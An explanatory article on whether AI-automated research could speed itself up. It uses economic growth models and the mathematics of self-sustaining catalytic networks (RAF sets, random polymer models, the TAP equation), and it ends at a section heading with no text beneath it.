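# Phase transitions in the feedback loops of AI-automated research and development

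## The question and the three thresholds it can mean

AI-automated research and development is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces later AI systems: writing training code, running experiments, generating training data and choosing what to try next. The leading AI companies already work this way to a large extent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%. This creates a feedback loop, because AI helps to make better AI, which then helps more. The question is how much of the work AI must take over before progress speeds itself up without more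 people or chips, and whether that change would be sudden.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic answer in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

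Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises, because they leave open how much better each successor is and how long it takes to design. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Research usually gets harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of AI gains that nobody can make twice: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Suppose each new machine is one and a half times as productive a researcher as the last, but each further improvement takes twice as much research. Every machine then builds a better successor, as Good said, but each step takes a third longer than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),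 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this objection to Good directly, and add that the loop can also stall on a bottleneck, a necessary task or input that improves slowly.

So the same loop can die out or accelerate, depending on the size of a few quantities. That is why people talk about phase transitions, which are changes in the kind of behaviour a system shows when some parameter passes a critical value. For example, when a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker, each trip around the circuit multiplies a sound by a factor set by the volume knob. If the factor is 0.9, a cough shrinks to an eighth of its strength after twenty trips. If a slight turn of the knob raises the factor to 1.1, the cough grows almost sevenfold in the same number of trips, and it keeps growing into a howl until the amplifier reaches its limit.

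### Three thresholds

AI research has at least three distinct critical points, but writers often conflate them under names such as "recursive self-improvement".

Closure is the state in which the loop can produce its successor without human researchers. If φ is the automated task share, the fraction of research work that AI can do without a human, then closure means φ = 1, whether work is measured in tasks, hours or cost. (The exact counterpart in the theory of catalytic networks is the RAF set, a set of reactions whose catalysts are all either produced by the set or supplied to it.) Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly stricter notion they call automatability, which requires AI to match human researchers at equal cost, though companies might still employ people.

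Self-sustaining acceleration means that the proportional growth rate of AI progress rises as AI improves, with human labour and computing power held fixed. A technology that improves by 30%, then 40%, then 55% in successive years is accelerating in this sense, whereas one that improves by 30% every year is not, even though its absolute gains grow each year.

A model has a finite-time singularity if its output goes to infinity at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) suggests treating such a date the way physicists often treat singularities in their own models, as a sign that the model must stop describing the system at some earlier point.

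### The idea production function

Most of this literature starts from an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published his version in 1995. It describes how research turns into technology:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, modellers often let A stand for efficiency, meaning how much useful work a system does per unit of computing power, partly because intelligence has no agreed scale. For example, Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating and exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. With this choice of A, the equation describes a growing supply of AI labour, which is not necessarily the same as growing intelligence.

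R is research input, from people or machines, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. It usually lies between 0 and 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 0.6, doubling research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The last exponent contains β, the difficulty exponent. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns speed into growth rate:

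growth rate = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With R fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so if β is above zero, a constant research staff achieves ever slower growth. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the number of researchers has too. The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power C. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so R = CA. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

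growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is above 1. At r = 1 growth is steadily exponential, and below 1 it fades. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

Equivalently, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table applies this rule to two made-up cases with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months. They differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find.

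| Doubling of efficiency | β = 0.4, r = 1.5 | β = 0.8, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | about 6 years | about 20 years |

The loop is useful even in the right-hand column. Without it, at β = 0.8, a human staff of fixed size that completed the first doubling in 12 months would need 147 years for the tenth.

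Research also requires computing power for experiments, which does not grow if the number of chips is fixed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying λ by α, the share of weight given to research labour rather than experiments in producing results. The return to research becomes λα/β. If labour carried half the weight, r in the left-hand case would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the loop would fade instead of exploding.

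### Crossing one threshold without the next

The right-hand column shows closure without acceleration, since AI does all the research there and progress still slows down. The jump at the start might mislead an observer. When AI takes over from people, the research workforce may grow enormously within a short time, and progress speeds up sharply whatever the value of r. Davidson and Houlden treat this initial speed-up as a separate parameter, with a median guess of eightfold, and let r govern only what happens afterwards. Their equations therefore allow an eightfold speed-up followed by a long slowdown. A similar "fizzle" was among the scenarios at a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the participants reached no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

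Acceleration does not require closure either. In Tadepalli's model, φ is measured in working hours and equals 1 − A^(−μ) for some positive μ. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so people always have some work left to do. Growth can still accelerate if AI becomes efficient quickly enough and the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. A fixed number of people then concentrate on an ever smaller share of the work, so they delay the whole process less and less.

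Acceleration and singularity are harder to distinguish, because in the equation above they occur together. In the left-hand column each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of only about 93 months. Tadepalli finds the same coincidence in his model. Ord shows that it arises because the equation uses a power of A. An alternative is dA/dt = A log A, which would hold if each of A researchers became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The growth rate still rises without limit, but A is finite at every date, because the doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no upper bound.

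Ord's second argument is the stronger one in practice. Each round of a real feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, because someone or something has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. If no round can be shorter than a week, only about 400 rounds fit into those 93 months, and 400 finite improvements do not add up to infinity. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. It seems very unlikely that it can, so acceleration without a singularity is the normal case, and the vertical curve is an artefact of treating the loop as continuous.

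AI can also speed up research several-fold without crossing any of the three thresholds. In the simplest case, new tools quadruple R once and then stop improving. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 4^λ, then declines as A rises. It is back where it began by the time efficiency has grown by a factor of 4^r (fourfold, if r = 1). Acceleration depends on how much additional help each further improvement in AI brings.

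Cunningham and colleagues try to measure that with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that a gain of roughly 15% in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point. They put the return to research at about 1, so the loop sustains itself only if each one-point rise makes research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for a model the company documented in April 2026, reported that AI made them four times as productive. If AI gave them no uplift 16 index points earlier, that fourfold increase works out to 9% per point.

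That is well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The comparison is rough, though, because it relies on a self-reported number and a poorly known return to research, and because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the newest points bring more than the early ones did. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it.

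### Loops of different speeds

The discussion so far concerns software, but AI can also speed up its own development through hardware and revenue. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data, and the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months (refining an existing model takes much less). In the second, AI designs better chips, and manufacturers need many months to adopt the designs and produce enough chips to matter. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, and the delay is building new factories, which takes years. Cunningham and colleagues describe a further loop, in which better AI earns revenue that buys computing power and data. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, although AI companies spend largely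 out of outside investment, so the money can arrive before the revenue.

A fast loop can still have limited power. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. He puts designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology at the other extreme of speed, with one round taking decades.

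Self-sustaining acceleration, as defined above, holds computing power fixed, so it tests only the software loop. The chip and revenue loops let computing power grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the sectors as one innovation network and finds that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops are jointly strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software loop with r below 1 could therefore still be part of a larger system that accelerates, but the pace would depend on how fast factories are built and investment is raised rather than on how fast models are trained.

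## When random catalytic networks become self-sustaining

The most exact theory of closure comes from research on the origin of life. A living cell depends on catalysts, molecules that make a reaction possible or faster and come out of it unchanged. The cell makes these catalysts itself, and it is hard to see how such a circle could have begun. In 1971, the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that a mixture with enough kinds of molecules almost surely contains a set of reactions that makes its own catalysts from simple ingredients, so the circle could begin without a lucky accident.

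Many biological molecules are polymers, chains of smaller units. A chain of ten units can form in nine ways, because any of its nine bonds could be the last to close (Kauffman and Roli, 2024). Longer chains can form in more ways, so as a mixture gains longer molecules, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of molecules. Kauffman assumes that each molecule has some small, fixed probability of catalysing each reaction. In his account in *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, the first catalysed reactions are isolated, then pairs and clusters appear, and then a few more catalysed reactions join the clusters into one giant network. At that point the mixture contains a self-sustaining set "with probability 1.0".

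Kauffman took this picture from the theory of random graphs, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi developed around 1960. If lines are drawn between randomly chosen pairs in a very large set of dots, a connected cluster containing a substantial share of the dots, called the giant component, appears once the number of lines per dot passes 0.5. At 0.45 lines per dot, the largest cluster holds a negligible share of the dots. Its share rises to about 18% at 0.55 lines per dot, 58% at 0.75, and 80% at one.

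Kauffman and Roli call this a "first-order phase transition" and say that self-sustaining chemistry arises through the same transition. Physicists normally use that term for jumps, such as the melting of ice, whereas the giant component grows continuously from zero, though very steeply. The two cases also differ in a more basic way, because a dot joins a cluster as soon as one line reaches it, while a reaction needs all its inputs and a catalyst, and the network has to be able to make them.

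### RAF sets and how to find them

A precise definition has to capture both requirements. Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011), in *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, start from a catalytic reaction system, which has three parts: a set X of molecule types, a set of reactions that turn some of these molecules into others, and a list of pairs (x, ρ), each meaning that molecule x catalyses reaction ρ. Some members of X form the food set F, which the environment supplies for free. For any collection S of reactions, let cl(F) be the food together with everything that the reactions in S can build from it, step by step. A non-empty S is a RAF set if it meets two conditions:

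- every reaction in S has at least one catalyst in cl(F);
- every input of every reaction in S is in cl(F).

The "RAF" in "RAF set" stands for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". No molecule needs to catalyse its own production, because the set only has to be self-sufficient as a whole.

A short algorithm finds the largest RAF set in any such system, or establishes that there is none. It starts with all the reactions and computes cl(F), ignoring catalysts. It then deletes every reaction that has an input missing from cl(F) or no catalyst in cl(F). Because these deletions may shrink cl(F), it recomputes cl(F) and repeats the deletion step until a round deletes nothing.

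The first five reactions in the table below come from *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2012). The molecules are strings of 0s and 1s, and the food set contains all six strings of length one or two. The sixth reaction is added here so that the algorithm has something to delete.

| Reaction | Inputs and product | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 0 → 100 | 01100 |
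| 2 | 01 + 100 → 01100 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 1 → 101 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 + 10 → 1110 | 101 |
| 5 | 1110 + 0 → 11100 | 101 |
| 6 | 00 + 1 → 001 | 0110 |

All the inputs are either food or products of other reactions, so no reaction is deleted for lack of inputs. But no reaction makes 0110, so the first round deletes reaction 6. The second round deletes nothing, so the remaining five reactions are the largest RAF set.

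If molecule 0 stops catalysing reaction 3 but still catalyses reaction 2, the next round deletes reaction 3. This removes 101 from cl(F), and since 101 was the only catalyst of reactions 4 and 5, the following round deletes both. Three of the five reactions have gone, although only one lost its catalyst directly. Reactions 1 and 2 survive because they depend only on each other and on food. If reaction 1 then loses its catalyst too, reaction 2 loses its input 100, and nothing is left. The damage depends on where in the network a catalyst is missing. If 101 had instead stopped catalysing only reaction 5, no other reaction would have been lost.

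In the example, reactions 3, 4 and 5 can start in order, because food catalyses reaction 3, which makes the catalyst for the other two. Reactions 1 and 2 can't start this way, because reaction 1 needs 01100 as a catalyst, and 01100 forms only in reaction 2, which needs the product of reaction 1. They can start only after reaction 1 has happened once without a catalyst, which happens at a very low rate. The definition of a RAF set permits sets that need an uncatalysed reaction to start.

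### The polymer model and Lifson's objection

Researchers have tested Kauffman's claim mostly on the binary polymer model, which extends the example above to all strings up to length n. Two strings can join into a longer one, or a string can split in two, and the food set is again the six shortest strings. The model assigns catalysts to reactions at random. If joining and the corresponding splitting count as one reaction, there are 2^(n+1) − 2 molecules and (n − 2)2^(n+1) + 4 reactions, or about n − 2 reactions per molecule. There are 2,046 molecules and 16,388 reactions at n = 10, and about 2 million molecules and 38 million reactions at n = 20.

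The main quantity is the level of catalysis f, the average number of reactions that one molecule catalyses. Unlike the automated share φ, it can be far above 1. If every molecule catalyses every reaction with a fixed probability, then f is that probability times the number of reactions, which grows exponentially with n. Lifson (1997) objected to this growth in *On the Crucial Stages in the Origin of Animate Matter*. According to Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, the objection is that Kauffman's argument requires a level of catalysis that rises exponentially with the size of the system. With a probability of one in 100,000, for example, the average molecule catalyses 0.16 reactions at n = 10, about 380 at n = 20 and about 600,000 at n = 30, which is more than any real molecule can catalyse. Kauffman's mixture becomes self-sustaining partly because the model makes each molecule a better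 catalyst as the mixture grows.

Lifson was right about the original argument, but its conclusion holds with much less catalysis. Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, proved that f only has to grow in proportion to n. If f = cn, the probability that a given reaction has no catalyst is about e^(−c) at any n, because there are roughly n times as many reactions as molecules. A string of length s + 1 can form by joining shorter strings in s ways, and all of these lack a catalyst with probability e^(−cs). There are 2^(s+1) strings of that length, so the expected number that the network cannot make from shorter ones is 2 × (2e^(−c))^s. If c is above ln 2 (about 0.69), this number shrinks as strings get longer, because the probability that every way of making a string lacks a catalyst falls faster than the number of strings grows. With c = 4, the probability that a RAF set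 exists is above 99% at every n.

The proof of the other direction is shorter. Every RAF set must contain a reaction that uses only food, and there are only a few dozen of those. If c is close to zero, probably none of them has a catalyst.

If no reaction can happen before its catalyst exists, the number of reactions each molecule catalyses must still grow exponentially with n, because Mossel and Steel show that each molecule must catalyse some fixed proportion of all reactions. At n = 20, one reaction in a thousand would mean 38,000 reactions per molecule, and by their bound the chance of a self-sustaining set would still be at most about 35%. The modest requirement for RAF sets therefore depends on rare uncatalysed reactions to produce the first catalysts.

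### What the simulations found

Hordijk and colleagues estimated how small f can be in practice, which the proof that linear growth is enough does not establish. They ran the deletion algorithm on between 100 and 1,000 random networks at each length n from 7 to 20, looking for the f at which half the networks contain a RAF set. This threshold followed the line f = 1.097 + 0.0189n, which gives only about 1.5 at n = 20. When they also required catalysts to match the shape of the reaction site, the threshold was higher for short molecules, but the difference disappeared by n = 16.

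The theoretical line, 1.634n, gives 32.7 at the same length. Much of the gap arises because the proof guarantees a RAF set that makes every molecule in the system, whereas the simulations accepted any RAF set at all. Most of the rest arises because the proof ignores splitting reactions, as Hordijk and Steel (2016), in *Autocatalytic Sets in Polymer Networks with Variable Catalysis Distributions*, later showed. They also proved that for the entire network to be a RAF set, f must grow with the square of n, at about 0.69n². The requirements at n = 20 are very different:

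| What the self-sustaining set must contain | Level of catalysis f at n = 20 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any reactions at all | 1.5 | Simulation, half of networks |
| Reactions that make every molecule | 13.6 | Simulation, half of networks |
| Reactions that make every molecule | 32.7 | Proof, at least half of networks |
| Every reaction | about 277 | Proof, limit for large n |

So this model has no single critical density of catalysis. Covering everything takes nearly 200 times as much catalysis as sustaining something.

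The first RAF set nevertheless appears abruptly. With a fixed catalysis probability of one in 100,000, Hordijk and colleagues found no RAF set in any network up to n = 12, but found one in 98% of networks at n = 13 and in all of them from n = 14. Part of this abruptness arises because increasing the length n from 12 to 13 more than doubles the number of reactions, which raises f from 0.8 to 1.8, past the critical value of about 1.3. The transition is still steep when f rises smoothly, and Hordijk and Steel conjecture that it becomes perfectly sharp in the limit of large n, at a critical ratio f/n that may be close to 0.02.

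### How much of the network ignites

When a random catalytic network first becomes self-sustaining, only a small share of its reactions is involved, and that share shrinks as the system grows. Hordijk and colleagues (2012) measured the largest self-sustaining set, called a RAF set, in networks at the threshold where half of them have one. It covered about 15% of the reactions in small systems and about 6% at n = 16. In Kauffman's picture, by contrast, most of the network becomes self-sustaining at once.

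The change is still a jump in absolute terms. Hordijk and Steel list the largest RAF set in each of thirty networks with n = 10, all close to the threshold. These sets range from 1,147 to 1,732 reactions, between 7% and 11% of the total. They also cite a proof that small RAF sets are very unlikely when catalysis is uniform. So these networks seem to go directly from no self-sustaining set to one with more than a thousand reactions. In this respect the transition is more abrupt than in the random graph that inspired the comparison, even though most of the reactions remain outside the set.

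After that, the set grows gradually. In ten other networks of the same size with f = 4, about three times the critical value, the largest RAF sets have around 6,400 reactions, or 39% of the total.

The sets also have parts that can sustain themselves separately, so a set can grow in stages rather than ignite all at once. Hordijk and colleagues repeatedly removed reactions from each set until it could lose no more without collapsing. The remaining core was about half of the full set in small systems and about a quarter at n = 16. In the five-reaction example, reaction 3 is such a core. If the food molecule 11 is missing at first, reaction 3 runs without it, reaction 4 joins when 11 arrives, and reaction 5 follows. If another self-sustaining set produced 11, it would make this growth possible.

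Hordijk and Steel found that when every molecule is equally likely to catalyse any reaction, the level of catalysis is lower inside a RAF set than in the network around it, and lower even than in networks with no RAF set. They had expected RAF sets to form where catalysis was densest. They suggest this is because many reactions have several catalysts when one would be enough, and RAF sets form where there is less of this redundancy. The average level of catalysis across a whole network is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular part of it can sustain itself.

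### When a few molecules do most of the catalysis

Real catalysts vary in how many reactions they catalyse. Hordijk and Steel compared the uniform model with three others. In the power-law model, most molecules catalyse few reactions or none, while a handful catalyse very many. In the sparse model, most molecules catalyse nothing and each of the others catalyses about one reaction in n. In the all-or-nothing model, a molecule catalyses either every reaction or none.

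They proved that the linear rule holds for all of these. As long as each molecule's reactions are a random selection, RAF sets become likely only once the average f grows in proportion to n. The distribution affects how sharp the transition is. In the all-or-nothing model, the probability of a RAF set is very nearly 1 − e^(−f/n). At n = 10 and f = 2, a uniform network almost always has a RAF set, while an all-or-nothing network has one only 18% of the time and does not reach 90% until f is about 23. The probability rises gradually in the all-or-nothing model because it depends on whether at least one universal catalyst exists.

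When such a catalyst does exist, the entire network immediately becomes a RAF set. This is the ignition that Kauffman described, and it happens in the model where the probability rises least abruptly. In the uniform model, the probability rises sharply at a threshold, but only part of the network becomes a RAF set.

*Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?* (Kim and Sönmez, November 2026) drops the assumption that a molecule is equally likely to catalyse any reaction. Two constructions prove that Mossel and Steel's criterion can then fail in both directions. In the first, one molecule made directly from food can catalyse its own production, and no other catalysis is possible. The average level of catalysis is practically zero, yet a RAF set almost certainly exists. In the second, every molecule catalyses a fixed fraction of all reactions except those that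 use only food, which have no catalysts. The average level of catalysis grows without limit, but no RAF set ever forms. At n = 20, the reactions that use only food make up just 36 of some 38 million joining reactions.

Their own criterion applies to each reaction separately. Every molecule x has a random weight W(x), which measures how active it is as a catalyst, and a compatibility K(x, ρ) with each reaction ρ. An overall intensity g scales all catalysis, so molecule x catalyses reaction ρ with probability 1 − exp(−g W(x) K(x, ρ)). Adding up W(x)K(x, ρ) over all molecules gives the reaction's catalytic mass M(ρ), and the probability that the reaction has no catalyst is exp(−g M(ρ)). As n grows, the probability that a RAF set exists tends to 1 if the smallest g M(ρ) among the joining reactions goes to infinity. It tends to 0 if g M(ρ) goes to zero for all the reactions that use only food.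 The theorem doesn't settle the cases in between.

Kim and Sönmez also find a further transition, which depends on how unequal the weights are and does not require molecules to prefer particular reactions. Suppose the probability that a weight exceeds w is w^(−a), so that a smaller a means more extreme inequality. Let N be the number of molecule types, and let compatibility be 1/N everywhere. If a is above 1, the weights have a finite average, and a RAF set becomes certain if g goes to infinity and impossible if g goes to zero. If a is below 1, the average weight is infinite, and the outcome depends in the same way on g^a N^(1−a) instead of g. This quantity can go to infinity, making RAF sets certain, even as g, the general intensity of catalysis, goes to zero. If a is exactly 1 and g goes to zero, the outcome depends on g log N.

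The reason is that the largest of N such weights is typically around N^(1/a). In the n = 20 system, which has 2 million molecules, setting a = 1/2 gives the median molecule a weight of 4 and the heaviest a weight of around 4 trillion. If g is 0.001, the median molecule catalyses about 0.07 reactions, but the average over all molecules is close to 1,500. Kim and Sönmez prove that, under a slightly stronger condition, a single molecule catalyses every reaction in some RAF set with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

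This is consistent with the linear rule of 2016. The intensity g differs from f, and Kim and Sönmez note that the earlier theorem also yields their thresholds for these unequal weights. As g falls, a few extreme molecules keep the average f high enough to satisfy the rule. The average is therefore almost useless for describing a typical molecule, and a search for the threshold would have to concentrate on the rare versatile catalysts.

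### A set that exists need not grow

RAF sets occur in real chemistry. Hordijk and Steel cite a laboratory network of 16 catalytic RNA molecules, and an analysis that found a RAF set of close to 1,800 reactions in the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. But all the theorems prove only that a RAF set exists in a fixed diagram of which molecules catalyse which reactions. In the model that *Evolution before genes* describes, a molecule either catalyses a reaction or does not, so a catalyst that doubles the speed of a reaction counts the same as one that multiplies it by a million.

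The basic definition also leaves out molecules that block reactions. When Hordijk and Steel let each molecule block an average of six reactions while catalysing four, at n = 10, the RAF sets they found shrank from about 6,400 reactions to about 2,600. If blocking increases in proportion to catalysis, RAF sets exist only within a limited range of catalysis levels, because above that range too many reactions are blocked. Mossel and Steel proved that blocking also makes deciding whether a RAF set exists NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

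Simulations that track the amount of each molecule over time are less encouraging than the theorems. Walker describes one study in which only 0.01% of cases showed a lasting increase in the mass of non-food molecules. In another, self-sustaining sets rarely formed spontaneously, and they were fragile because completing the catalytic loop could depend on a single rare reaction. Hordijk and colleagues consider a RAF set necessary but not sufficient for self-sustaining chemistry, since side reactions can use up its ingredients and its products can break down faster than it replaces them.

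Hordijk and Steel point out that a RAF set can in principle grow exponentially once all its catalysts are present. Its growth rate would rise only if the catalysts themselves improved, and in all of these models their effectiveness is fixed.

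## Catalytic models of technology and what supports them

Kauffman and several co-authors have applied the theory of catalytic networks to goods, inventions and ideas. In their analogy, a hammer is a catalyst because it helps make a table without being used up, and the economy that uses hammers also makes them. The resulting models differ in which quantity must pass a critical value, and few have been compared with data.

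### Goods made from pairs of goods

*The phase transition in random catalytic sets* (Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, 2005) starts from a list of all possible products, only some of which exist at first. Random rules determine which pairs of products can make which others, and on average r/2 different pairs can make any given product. Here r is the density of productive pairs, not the return to research. The model's only two parameters are r and the share of products that exist at the start.

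Let x be the share of all products that exist at some later point. By their equation, each new product leads to about r x (1 − x) further ones in the next round. The factor x reflects the new product's need for existing partners, and 1 − x accounts for pairs whose product already exists. Each round adds more than the last if the result is above 1 and less if it is below 1, in which case the process soon stops. The expression peaks at r/4, when half of all products exist, so a runaway is impossible if r is below 4, which corresponds to two productive pairs per product. For r below 4, final diversity rises smoothly with initial diversity.

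Above that density, a small increase in the starting number of products can cause a large jump in the final number. With r = 6, a system that starts with 9% of all possible products ends with about 15%, while one that starts with 11% ends with nearly all of them. The starting share needed for the jump shrinks as the number of productive pairs grows, and is roughly 1/(2r) of all products when r is large. The critical density of rules therefore depends on how many products already exist.

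Hanel and colleagues mention the Industrial Revolution, the Renaissance and the Cambrian explosion of animal life as transitions of this kind but offer no data on any of them. It may be impossible to measure r for the Renaissance. The model also leaves out both selection and the ways products can hinder one another.

### What a closed cycle does to growth

*Autocatalytic Sets and the Growth of Complexity in an Evolutionary Model* (Jain and Krishna, 1998) tracks the amounts of different species as well as their variety. The model has a fixed number of species, usually 100, and an arrow from one species to another means the first catalyses production of the second. Each population grows in proportion to the populations of its catalysts. Once the relative populations have settled, the simulation removes one of the least populated species and adds a new one with random arrows.

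In this model, a set is autocatalytic if every member has a catalyst inside the set. This is looser than the definition of a RAF set, because the model assumes plentiful raw materials.

The test for such a set is the network's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each round in the long run. If A helps B and B helps C, a disturbance passes along the chain and disappears after reaching C, so the eigenvalue is 0. If C also helps A, the disturbance circulates forever at the same size, and the eigenvalue is 1. Extra arrows within the loop raise it further. The eigenvalue is therefore at least 1 if the network contains a cycle and 0 otherwise.

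Growth becomes exponential when the first cycle forms. In the chain, A stays constant, B grows in proportion to time and C in proportion to time squared, so the growth rates of B and C fall towards zero. In the cycle, all three grow at a constant rate equal to the eigenvalue. The growth rate increases only if the eigenvalue rises as the set gains more internal routes.

The gap between 0 and 1 exists only because every arrow in the model has strength 1. If each arrow had strength 0.5, the three-species cycle would still be closed, but its eigenvalue would be 0.5 and a disturbance would halve at every step. A diagram of what helps what can therefore establish closure, but establishing amplification requires knowing the strengths of the links.

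In one run with 100 species and about 25 arrows, no cycle existed until step 1,643, when a random newcomer closed one. By step 2,589 the autocatalytic set included every species. The set grew because any newcomer that received an arrow from it became a member, and only species outside it were removed, since their populations were far smaller. When Jain and Krishna removed species at random instead, cycles formed and disappeared, and the number of arrows did not build up.

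This model has no critical density of catalysis, because a cycle eventually forms at any density above zero. Halving the density makes the average wait for the first cycle about four times as long and the growth that follows about half as fast.

The sets also collapse. Once a set includes every species, the next removal has to hit a member. Jain and Krishna, in *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model*, counted 701 crashes in 1.55 million steps, each wiping out more than half of the species. In 612 of them, nothing survived of the core, the group of mutually supporting cycles that keeps the set going:

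- In 136 cases the crash left no cycle at all. The eigenvalue just before was always 1, which means that the core was a single loop with no spare route.
- In 241 cases a newly formed cycle displaced the old core.
- In 235 cases the core lost an important member, and a cycle that had formed earlier on the fringe took over.

Innovation was a major cause of collapse as well as growth. At step 6,062, for example, a new five-species cycle formed downstream of a two-species core. Both had an eigenvalue of 1, but the old core also catalyzed the new cycle's growth. The new cycle outgrew the core, and the number of surviving species fell from 89 to 32.

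### The TAP equation

The models so far limit how many things can exist. Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) has no such limit. The adjacent possible is everything one step away from what exists now, and the theory counts the ways to reach it by combining existing things. With a term for loss, the equation is

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i)

M is the number of kinds of goods and μ is the share that disappears in each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and α_i is the probability that such a combination gives a useful new good.

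Suppose that every combination of two or more goods works and nothing disappears. Two goods form one pair, which makes three goods. Three goods form three pairs and one triple, which makes seven. Seven goods form 120 combinations, which makes 127, and the next number is about 10^38. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, work through this sequence and then let most combinations fail. If only 1% succeed, the equation gives a long flat stretch first (it allows fractions of a good):

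| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of goods | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 | about 26 | over 10 billion |

The rise is steep because each extra good at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next good takes at most half as long. In continuous time this produces a finite-time singularity. If one combination in 10,000 succeeds, the flat stretch lasts about 7,800 steps, but the explosion still happens. Without losses, then, the success rate determines when the explosion happens but has no critical value.

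Losses do create a threshold. In the 1% example, the goods die out if more than 0.5% of them disappear per step, and their number explodes if fewer do. Chance matters near the boundary. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, ran a random version ten times, starting from ten goods with a loss rate of 1%. The number of goods exploded in seven runs and fell to zero in three, and the outcome was uncertain until a run had about 100 goods. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites work in which the ageing of innovations prevents the singularity in some cases.

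Cortês and colleagues also tried a version in which people can improve single goods as well as combine them. Growth is then exponential, at a steady 1% per step, with essentially no sign of the explosion that comes at about step 210, when there are only about 17 goods.

The weakest point of the TAP equation is that it assumes research effort is never scarce. The number of successful trials rises with the number of combinations, regardless of how many inventors there are, whereas progress in the idea production function depends on research input. With a thousand goods, inventors would have about 41 billion groups of four to try. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits the explosion, but they leave it for future work. Without that limit, the equation is of little use for judging whether research can speed itself up.

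The historical support is thin too. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) combined the equation with a simple model of output and fitted the result to world economic output from AD 1 to 2015. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, because tinkering was bound to produce a takeoff eventually. But their model uses nine parameters to match a curve whose one main feature is a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. It also takes population as given, and population grew more than fortyfold over the period. Steel and colleagues call the match qualitative and note a rival explanation in which outside changes, such as mass production and global transport, raised the rate of innovation.

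Koppl and colleagues caution against such fits with an example from 1960, when von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population growth to a singularity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since about 1970.

### Simulated goods, real patents and stone tools

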